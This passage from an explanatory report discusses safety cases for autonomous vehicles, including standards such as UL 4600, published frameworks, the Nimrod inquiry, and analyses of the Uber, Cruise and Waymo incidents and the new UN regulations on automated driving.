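| It detects pedestrians in time to stop | Video of 50,000 pedestrians, by day and night, in which people marked every pedestrian they could see |
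| It recognises who is about to cross | A comparison of its predictions with what 20,000 pedestrians did |
| Its planner gives way to everyone it expects to cross | A proof about the planner's decision module, and simulations |
| Its brakes carry out the planner's commands | Analyses and fault tests under ISO 26262 |
| The complete car stays within the limit | 30,000 encounters in test drives, without a failure |

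The number in the last row comes from the same calculation as Kalra and Paddock's mileage. A car that failed on average once per 10,000 encounters would have a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 without a failure.

That test covers only one version of the software on the streets where the company tested it, so the safety case still needs the other six sub-claims. The evidence for them gives some reason to expect the same result elsewhere, and helps engineers find the cause if the car fails.

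A *defeater* is a doubt that would undermine a claim. Suppose a delivery truck double-parks just before a crossing, and a pedestrian steps out from behind it when the car is 10 metres away. At 40 km/h, with a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², the car needs about 16 metres to stop, so it hits her at about 30 km/h.

The detection evidence doesn't cover this, because the people marking the video could mark only pedestrians they could see. The test drives should have covered it, but they could have missed it if the company did most of them at weekends, when there are few deliveries. If one weekday encounter in 4,000 happens this way, the claim is false, even though every test result in the table is genuine.

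The company could add a sub-claim that the car slows down whenever it can't see both ends of a crossing. To stop within 10 metres, the car would have to approach at no more than about 30 km/h. Engineers would then need evidence for the new sub-claim, for example from tests with a dummy hidden behind a truck.

### A priority rule in the case

In a rulebook, the duty to yield would probably rank below avoiding collisions and above progress and comfort. The corresponding claim in the safety case is that the planner never fails to yield in order to save time. Engineers can test this claim by examining every simulated failure to yield and checking that a higher-ranked rule required it.

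The ranking also affects how the company should word its main claim. Suppose someone steps onto the far end of a wide crossing while a truck is following the car too closely for the car to stop safely. If avoiding a collision ranks above yielding, the planner may correctly keep going, and the pedestrian has to wait. The company must either list this exception in its definition of yielding or count the event as a failure. Without the exception, the car could follow its priority order and still make the claim false.

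After release, the company can use the same rule to decide what to count. Wagner and Carlan attach *safety performance indicators* to the claims in a case. Engineers gather evidence to support a claim before release, then use the indicators to discover when it may be false. Some indicators, such as the sensor failure rate, can warn of trouble early. Others count events that have already happened on the road, including crashes and violations of traffic rules.

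If 1,000 cars each meet pedestrians at 20 crossings a day, the fleet has 140,000 encounters a week. At the claimed limit, it would fail to yield about 14 times a week. If the company counts 30 failures in a week, chance is a poor explanation, because a fleet at the limit would have 30 or more in only about one week in 7,000.

The company then has to act on the result, which Wagner and Carlan say could mean grounding the fleet while engineers look for the cause. They acknowledge that weighing safety against keeping the service running is difficult. A company should decide before release how many failures would stop the fleet, because it will have customers waiting afterwards.

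A violation rate is much better at disproving a claim than at confirming it, because the car's log leaves out any pedestrian the car failed to detect. So the company also needs people to review samples of raw video and follow up complaints. Even an accurate count doesn't show that yielding is ranked correctly or defined sensibly.

### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles. The first edition, published in April 2020, is 281 pages long, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Most of it lists things that a developer might forget, from lightning striking a moving car to pieces of black tyre tread on fresh black asphalt. ULSE, which publishes the standard, also gives the examples of mud on a sensor and a pedestrian who enters the road unexpectedly.

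Each clause contains a requirement followed by prompts, which the standard labels mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. Philip Koopman, the lead technical contributor, told Mobility Engineering that developers only have to address the items that matter for their vehicle. A prompt about parked vehicles that hide pedestrians could have revealed the gap in the crossing claim before anyone was hurt.

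Koopman said of UL 4600, "We're standardizing the safety case." The standard doesn't prescribe sensors or a driving test. When the panel of 31 experts approved the standard, the industry hadn't settled on one technology or one way of testing, so a detailed pass mark could have excluded good designs. The disadvantage is that each developer has to justify its own limit on failures. One company might accept one failure to yield per 10,000 encounters and another might accept one per 1,000, and both could conform if they defended their choices well enough.

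Conformance requires a self-audit and an independent assessment. The assessor may be an employee, although Koopman encourages companies to use an outside organisation. An assessor can add a lot by looking for defeaters that the writers missed or preferred to ignore. The company gets no special certificate and doesn't have to announce the result, so the public may never learn what the assessor found.

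Waymo (2025) announced an outside audit of its safety case programme by TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company. TÜV SÜD examined how Waymo creates claims, identifies evidence and manages its safety case, and interviewed staff to check that they followed the policies. It confirmed that the programme met the requirements of ISO 15026-2, an international standard for such cases, and followed an industry guide to assessing safety cases. This is useful evidence that Waymo uses its process in practice. But the announcement reports no separate finding that the argument succeeds or that the cars are safe enough.

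### Published frameworks

Companies usually publish the framework that organises their safety case but keep most of the evidence private. Uber's self-driving division published its framework in 2019, and Aurora, which later acquired the division, adopted it. According to Wagner and Carlan, Aurora's safety case makes five claims: that the vehicle drives proficiently, that it is fail-safe, that it copes with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events, that it keeps improving, and that the company is trustworthy.

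Three other frameworks divide the problem differently:

| Framework | Main claim | Main parts | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | The service poses no unreasonable risk | Hazards from the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the running of the service | Tables in ordinary language |
| Open Autonomy | The automated driver is safe enough for its ODD | A sound organisation, safe design and safe operation | GSN |
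| MISRA | Everyone has taken all appropriate measures to prevent harm | The vehicle, the people in it, and the roads with their supporting services | GSN |

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains Waymo's approach to building a safety case but doesn't present the case itself. Waymo uses many methods to assess its cars and makes the same kind of argument for each. The main claim is that the method has an explicit acceptance criterion and covers a stated part of the problem. One sub-claim is that the criterion is reasonable, and another is that credible evidence shows the car meets it.

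For example, Waymo's collision avoidance tests require its software to do at least as well overall as a model driver in conflicts that somebody else starts. The tests provide no evidence about conflicts that the Waymo car starts, and weaker evidence about the most severe crashes. Stating these limits shows what other methods have to cover.

Favarò and colleagues don't use GSN diagrams. They cite safety researcher Nancy Leveson's criticism that such diagrams can encourage confirmation bias, and they admit that it may apply to their own structure too. Their tables therefore have one column for the limitations of each argument and another for alternatives the writers rejected. In the crossing case, the limitations column should have recorded that the drives were mostly on weekends.

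The Open Autonomy framework comes from Edge Case Research, a company that advises developers of autonomous vehicles. The company also had a large part in UL 4600, since Koopman was its chief technology officer and Wagner its chief executive. Wagner and Carlan begin the argument with the organisation because readers have to trust the people who produced the evidence. They published the first nine levels of the argument, which is unusually open, but these levels are mostly about processes. A developer still has to supply the arguments about its own cameras, maps and planner.

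MISRA is a group of manufacturers, suppliers, consultants and academics. Its *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) treats the vehicle as one part of a transport service and warns that the main claim may be false even if the claims about every part are true. Suppose a city moves a crossing 20 metres down the street. The road authority paints it correctly and the car follows its map correctly, but the map is out of date because the road authority and the carmaker each assumed the other would update it. MISRA notes that no organisation is responsible for checking that all these assumptions fit together.

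More recent work focuses on doubts, release decisions and new kinds of software. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* builds on Assurance 2.0, a method in which people deliberately search for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the safety argument. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues propose criteria for the review a company holds before releasing a new version. Mudunuri and colleagues combine UL 4600 with ISO/TS 5083, the standard for the automated driving system as a whole.

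*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) covers vision-language-action models, which are learned models that turn camera images and language into driving commands. If one network handles most of the driving task, engineers can't easily test detection, prediction and planning as separate sub-claims, so they may have to rely more on tests of the complete car. The paper also cites SMIRK, an automatic emergency braking system for pedestrians. SMIRK's developers published its complete safety case, which gives outsiders a rare chance to examine the evidence as well as the outline, though only for one function.

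### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case completed in 2005 concluded that the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, was safe. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

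Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years (quoted in Aerossurance, *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). They therefore looked for support for a conclusion they already believed. A company whose cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles safely could make the same mistake about its next software release or the next city it enters.

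In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) traced the danger to design choices from the 1960s onwards, which left fuel close to pipes at 400 degrees, and to leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that alarmed nobody. The safety case didn't address the lack of fire suppression.

When officials signed off the case, 40% of the risks it listed had not been properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. This was worse than leaving a hazard off the list, because even a reviewer who knew nothing about fuel systems could have asked why so many entries were still open.

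The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to inquiry figures quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The ministry had outsourced the work to the aircraft's manufacturers. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in it, and few of them knew it existed. According to Haddon-Cave, the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

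He found similar problems in military safety cases generally, including audits that checked process rather than substance. An inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Audits of a car company's safety case process have the same limitation, however careful they are.

Haddon-Cave also distrusts large GSN diagrams, and has seen some that were several yards long. They start from the goal of showing that something is safe, and their complexity can give readers "false comfort". He still considers safety cases invaluable, but he recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the people who operate and maintain the equipment help to write them. For the crossing claim, those people would include test drivers, who would probably have mentioned the delivery trucks.

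When a company writes its own safety case, the people involved have a stake in its conclusion. Favarò and colleagues describe a compromise in which safety experts who didn't develop the assessment methods write the case, the methods' owners correct it, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. This is sensible, but all of these people work for Waymo, so it doesn't replace outside review.

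### Can confidence be calculated?

Some engineers would like to express the strength of a safety case as a number. Suppose the main claim depends on ten sub-claims, all of which must be true. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each and they are independent, the confidence that all ten are true is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

So ten claims that are each convincing on their own give only 60% confidence together. To reach 95% overall, the reviewer would need about 99.5% confidence in each. A reader who finds every step of a long argument plausible may therefore still have good reason to doubt its conclusion.

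But the 60% figure assumes that the sub-claims are independent, and they rarely are, because the same engineers, test drives and simulator often support several of them. The overall confidence would be 95% if the ten claims could only be true or false together, and 50% if no two could be false at once. The reviewer usually doesn't know where between these limits the answer lies.

The result also depends on how the writers draw the diagram. If they merge the ten claims into two broader ones and the reviewer is again 95% confident in each, the total rises to 90% without any new evidence. The 95% is also often only a judgement. A statistical test can support a figure for the 30,000 crossings, but no comparable test gives the probability that lawyers have defined yielding correctly.

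If confidence in the argument is 60%, the chance that the car is dangerous can still be lower than 40%. A claim of at most one failure per 10,000 encounters is false whether the true rate is 1.1 or 100, but a rate of 1.1 would hardly matter. Tests of the complete car may also support the main claim directly, even when the evidence for one sub-claim is weak.

The most serious objection is that the sum includes only the claims somebody wrote down. MISRA's warning applies here, since all ten claims could be true and the main claim still false. In the crossing example, a reviewer could have been 99% confident in every row of the table without thinking of the truck. Such sums are a reasonable way to find the weakest parts of an argument, but a company shouldn't use one as its reason to release a car.

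### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer can check the structure of a safety case without knowing much about cars. Every claim should lead to evidence, and every term should mean the same thing throughout. If the case claims that the car "yields", meaning that the pedestrian doesn't have to step back, but the testers counted only collisions, the evidence supports a different claim.

Tracing the evidence takes more work because the reviewer follows each reference to the original records and checks, for instance, that the software in the 30,000 encounters is the software the company wants to release. Wagner and Carlan want software to automate part of this by identifying which claims a change affects, but they expect companies to need time to reach that standard.

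The reviewer can judge the quality of the evidence by repeating a sample of the tests, having other people mark some of the video again, and asking who chose the test routes. The reviewer would see from the dates in the logs that most drives took place at weekends. A good reviewer would then ask what is different on weekdays, and might discover the truck.

No one can prove that the list of hazards is complete, but a reviewer can find out how the company searched for them, whether it asked drivers and pedestrians, and how often testing still reveals new ones. The list is clearly unfinished if every month of driving adds another kind of hazard. If several months add none, the remaining hazards may be rare, or the company may be testing on the same quiet streets.

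## What have crashes and recalls shown about each approach?

A crash or a recall can reveal a hazard that a company had not listed. Three cases are documented in detail. A test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a pedestrian in 2018, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman along a street in 2023, and Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in 2025 and 2026. It helps to compare them by asking which rule the car broke, whether a component failed, whether crash statistics would have revealed the problem, and which claim in a safety case would have been false. The answers about safety cases are inferences.

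Three cases can illustrate how cars fail, but we can't use them to rank the approaches, because nobody investigates the crashes that a good rule or a well-designed brake controller prevented.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental ADS hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

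| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
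| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the system changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. Each time it relabelled the woman, it treated her as a new object with no known speed and usually assumed that she was standing still. If it kept labelling her a vehicle or bicycle for a little longer, it assumed that she would travel along her lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its design didn't allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

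The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not respond for one second. Uber called this "action suppression". Its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they added the delay to give the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. The system didn't alert her until the delay ended, when it sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

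The system braked hard only if it could avoid the collision without braking at more than 7 m/s² or increasing its braking by more than 5 m/s² per second. If it couldn't avoid the collision within those limits, it didn't brake hard to reduce the speed of impact. Gerdes and Thornton's first rule has the same defect when read literally. Censi and colleagues avoid it by scoring a collision by its energy.

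But removing the one-second delay wouldn't have helped much by itself. Under the second limit, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, and it had only 1.2. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, it would still have hit her at more than 30 mph, compared with less than 20 mph if it had braked fully from the first instant. The larger mistake came in the preceding four seconds, when the car had detected her but failed to predict where she was going.

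The NTSB found that the woman violated Arizona law by crossing where she did. Arizona also requires drivers to "exercise due care to avoid colliding with any pedestrian on any roadway", which the car arguably failed to do, though the NTSB doesn't assign legal fault. A planner that ranked collisions by fault might have treated this one as less serious than hitting somebody on a crosswalk, but it would still have had to put avoiding it ahead of a smooth ride.

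The system reported no sensor or system failures on the trip, and investigators found no relevant mechanical defects. The software did what its designers intended, so the case seems to fall clearly under ISO 21448, which covers inadequate specifications, rather than ISO 26262.

The car also lacked a priority rule at a lower level, between its two braking systems. Whenever Uber's system was driving, it switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere and partly because the brake module had no way to prioritize if both sent it a braking command. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided the collision in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo was testing its own product, but the result suggests that somebody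 should have set the priority between the two systems before the car went on the road.

Uber's crash record gave no warning that one of its cars would hit a pedestrian. Its test vehicles had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of those another vehicle hit the Uber car. None involved hitting a pedestrian. Uber's cars had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about 0.006 deaths over that distance, so the absence of deaths was almost no evidence that the cars were safe. A count of how often the software changed its classification of an object could have been much more informative, since operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers.

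Uber had no formal safety plan at the time of the crash. A safety case would probably have relied on the claim that the operator would take over when the software failed. Uber already had evidence against that claim. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, although it checked the videos infrequently. In autumn 2017 it also reduced the crew from two people to one. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

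Uber later changed the software to keep each object's history when the object's label changed, allow for jaywalking, and remove the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. It then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

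The technical account comes from Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, so it is less independent than the NTSB's work. Koopman (2024) bases a safety analysis of the crash on it and notes that the public version is redacted. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the robotaxi had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before the first collision. After hitting her, it mistook the impact for a side collision, so it pulled over towards the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* attributes this to the car failing to detect where the woman was, misjudging which part of it had hit her, and being wrong about its own position.

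Leaving the traffic lane after a crash is a sensible general rule, because a car stopped there may cause a second crash or block an ambulance. But a car must not move if somebody may be underneath it, and any reasonable priority order would put that exception above clearing the lane.

That order wouldn't have helped here if the rule against moving applied only when the car detected a person. The car didn't know where she was, so it would have found no violation of the higher rule and obeyed the lower one. A proof about safe distances has the same limitation, because it also depends on what the car perceives.

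A different rule might have worked. The car had been tracking a pedestrian just before the impact, so she had to be nearby. Engineers could require the car to stay put after any contact until it has accounted for everyone it was tracking nearby, or until a person has checked. The car would then need evidence that it was safe to move, and missing information would keep it still. The drawback is that some cars would block a lane after hitting a traffic cone. Nothing in the published findings shows that Cruise considered such a rule, though it is easier to think of one after the crash.

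All three errors were in what the software inferred, and none was itself a broken part. Crash statistics would also have been a poor guide. Cruise's early driverless crash rate in San Francisco was well above that of human ride-hailing drivers, a reason for general concern. But a crash counts once whether the car then stays still or drags someone, so the rate couldn't have shown that the pullover was a problem. Testers would have had to examine what the cars did after each contact, including simulated contacts that left people on the ground.

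The false claim in a safety case would have been that the car reaches a safe state after a collision. Engineers often treat a stationary car at the side of the road as the safe state. That is right for most failures, but this car was safer where it had first stopped.

Aurora's framework also includes the claim that the company itself is trustworthy. That claim failed for Cruise in the days after the crash, and the company's dealings with regulators show why the claim belongs in a safety case. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, one stated reason was that the company hadn't disclosed the dragging in a meeting on the morning after the crash. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise initially told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman.

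Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had happened. According to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*, the firm found the evidence didn't establish an intention to mislead. Cruise had played, or tried to play, a video that showed the dragging, but transmission problems kept some officials from seeing that part, and Cruise's staff didn't mention the dragging aloud.

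Smith (2024), a legal commentator at Stanford, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the firm's report doesn't cover General Motors' internal discussions. He also notes that Cruise did mention the dragging in a later written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The finding about intent therefore calls for some caution. Whatever Cruise intended, a regulator who learns of the most important fact late has good reason to doubt the rest of the company's evidence.

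After the pedestrian incident, Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

### Waymo and stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and to remain stopped. Waymo's cars repeatedly broke this clear rule while their crash statistics were far better than those of human drivers.

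NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo on 17 October 2025 after a media report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car with nobody at the wheel that came out of a side street and stopped beside a bus with flashing lights. The car then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

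The cause was that the system could prioritise getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted in December, Waymo explained that its cars are meant to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. A car that had stopped for a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way. An update corrected this priority.

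The feature had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. A release of 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. The software started treating its own car as being in the way only after this change. The car's behaviour could therefore change without anyone changing a priority. Censi and colleagues' theorem guarantees that some additions to a rulebook preserve earlier preferences, but it does not cover cases where new predictions alter the scores.

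A published order of rules might have exposed the mistake if it had been detailed enough. Ranking "Don't block priority vehicles" above many other rules looks reasonable when the vehicle is a fire engine. A reader would see the problem only after noticing that a school bus is both a vehicle to make way for and a vehicle to stop for. It's unclear from the recall report whether Waymo's planner uses a written list, so this is speculation.

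Waymo reported no collisions connected with the defect, so it did not show up in crash statistics, however many miles the fleet had driven. Counting violations worked much better. The first event that Waymo later attributed to the defect happened on 22 September. In October, engineers found the cause while analysing an increase in the number of cars passing buses with the stop arm out. Waymo decided on 30 October to send out a special update and installed it in the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. The recall of 3,067 vehicles followed in December, after every car had received the update. By then Waymo knew of 12 related citations.

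Wagner and Carlan's safety performance indicators are meant to give this kind of warning. The company discovered from a count of violations, before anybody was hurt, that the claim "the car stays stopped until the bus switches off its signals" was false.

### After the update

The violations continued. The Austin school district, in a letter that NHTSA has published, complained of 19 since the start of the school year. School Bus Fleet quotes the district as saying that five came after Waymo's letter of 5 November, in which the company said software updates were in place to solve the problem. Some of those five may have involved cars without the update, which did not reach the whole fleet until 17 November. But CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January 2026 that the Austin total had reached at least two dozen, with at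 least four since the update. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, gives totals of 23 for Austin and nine for Atlanta.

A later incident, in Austin on 12 January, had a quite different cause. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus picking up children. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out.

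Here the car seems to have had its priorities right, since it stopped and waited for an answer, but the remote assistant's answer was wrong. Neither the software update nor a proof about the planner could have prevented that. A safety case would have needed a separate claim that remote assistants identify a stopped school bus correctly, with evidence such as a test of their answers to recorded scenes. It would also have needed to justify letting one mistaken answer override flashing lights and two stop arms. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause.

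Five human drivers passed the same bus. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the company's cars were safer than human drivers around school buses, and that human drivers in Austin had once committed more than 10,000 school bus violations a year. Waymo's two dozen violations in half a school year come to about 50 in a full one, or 0.5% of 10,000, so its cars were less likely than human drivers to pass a stopped bus only if they made up more than about 0.5% of the traffic that met one. The real threshold is higher, because human violations had since fallen. Outsiders can't check Peña's claim without knowing Waymo's share of that traffic.

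Even if the claim is true, it doesn't answer the school district's complaint. Human drivers make their mistakes individually, so fining one doesn't correct the others, whereas a fleet repeats the same mistake until its owner changes the software or keeps the cars away. Austin asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused, although it could have stopped at once and would have lost only a few hours of service a day.

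On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo had finished updating the cars. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus without receiving a citation.

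The NTSB's investigation, which began in January 2026, is also unfinished. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The NTSB can recommend changes but can't enforce them.

### A child in Santa Monica, 2026

In each of these cases, investigators found a mistake in the software's design, its perception or the advice it received. A crash on 23 January 2026 raises a different problem, because the car may have reacted very well but still been driving too fast. A child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near her school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Blad quotes Waymo's statement that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact.

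Waymo added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at that speed carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. If the figures are right, the car's perception and braking worked, and the event would meet an acceptance criterion based on an attentive driver's reactions.

But the comparison appears to start both drivers at the same speed. Braking that slows a car from 17 mph to 6 would stop a car travelling at just under 16 mph over the same distance. By this rough calculation, driving just over 1 mph slower could have prevented the contact. Other children and a crossing guard were in the area, and a careful human driver might well have slowed down before seeing this child.

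NHTSA opened an investigation into how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, including whether they keep to the speed limit. A car can obey the limit and still go too fast for a street where parked vehicles hide children. One RSS rule requires caution where visibility is limited, but engineers still have to decide how suddenly to assume a hidden child might appear, and that assumption determines how slowly the car must pass a double-parked SUV.

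## What do regulators require?

Whether the Waymo car in Santa Monica was going slowly enough depends on which driver it has to match. New international rules use a "competent and careful human driver" as the benchmark. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in which governments agree on vehicle standards, approved Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) and UN Regulation 185, which both contain this benchmark.

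### Who has to follow the UN rules

The two texts share their technical requirements but belong to different treaties, because countries check new vehicles in different ways. Under *type approval*, which the EU uses, an authority must test and approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the rules. Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals, and GTR 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, describes GTR 26 as an attempt to set a common baseline across both systems.

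Regulation 185 doesn't bind anyone yet. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the members of the 1958 agreement six months to object. If more than a fifth of them do, the regulation fails. Otherwise it should enter into force around 30 January 2027 for every member that hasn't objected or given notice that it won't apply the regulation from that date. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News had expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, which conflicts with the six-month objection period.

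GTR 26 has formally existed since the June vote. According to the session report, reproduced in *ADS* (2026) by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, twelve parties voted for it, including the EU, China, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. Carmakers have to follow it only in countries that have put it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party should begin that process after the vote, and a party that decides it can't adopt the text has to explain why in writing. Countries may set stricter rules.

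Officials are still writing guidance on interpreting both texts. The guidance would add no requirements and its examples wouldn't be compulsory, according to the proposed introduction summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. In September 2026, the UN working party on automated vehicles agreed to send a revised version to the World Forum for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Regulation 185 could therefore enter into force about two months before its guidance is adopted.

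### What manufacturers have to do

Some duties concern the company rather than the car. A manufacturer must have a *safety management system*, which consists of the policies, responsibilities and checks it uses to manage safety from development until after the cars enter service. Internal and external auditors must examine it periodically. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had no formal safety plan and seldom reviewed videos of its operators. An auditor could have discovered both problems from the company's records.

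The manufacturer must also argue in a written safety case that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation 185, and a designated assessor reviews it under GTR 26.

Evidence for the safety case has to come from simulation, test tracks and public roads. A simulator can model the car or the people around it inaccurately, so the manufacturer must show that the simulation results are credible. One of the last amendments before the vote, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), required manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. Authorities can run their own tests to check the results, though the draft GTR left that decision to each country.

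Manufacturers have to monitor their cars in service and report "critical" and "significant" occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The draft's thresholds included injuries that need medical attention and damage that requires a tow truck. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and autonomous vehicle developers in the United States, objected that the injury threshold would cover someone going to a pharmacy for a bandage. That is a fair complaint about paperwork, but a company that reported only injuries and damage would have left out Waymo's school bus violations, which caused neither.

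Regulators are also looking for warning signs that precede crashes. The European Commission presented research on this in October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises. The research used data on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study of human driving. Given one random crash and one random stretch of normal driving, comparing the gap to the vehicle ahead would correctly identify the crash about 88% of the time, and comparing the time to collision would do so about 83% of the time. These measures are promising for rear-end crashes. They seem much less useful for a child hidden behind a parked car, because neither can be measured until the child appears.

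Finally, each car must record safety-related data in a standard format and protect it from manipulation. Investigators used this kind of data to reconstruct the Tempe crash second by second.

In March 2026, Japan's representative, a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules, told the World Forum that they rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Sidley points out that the draft GTR set no numerical performance requirements. Each company has to choose and defend its own limits, as under UL 4600.

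In September 2026, the United Kingdom submitted a paper listing requirements in Regulation 185 that have no specific assessment provisions, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement. Two authorities could therefore check the same requirement differently, even though each is expected to recognise the other's approvals under the agreement.

### The competent and careful driver

This benchmark sounds stricter than the average human crash rate, but it has no numerical value. Under the proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, it is a general concept, and each manufacturer has to explain how it defines and applies the benchmark, taking account of differences between countries. A manufacturer may compare the ADS with a reference driver, assess its behaviour, or combine several approaches. The guidance doesn't treat any single approach as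 better.

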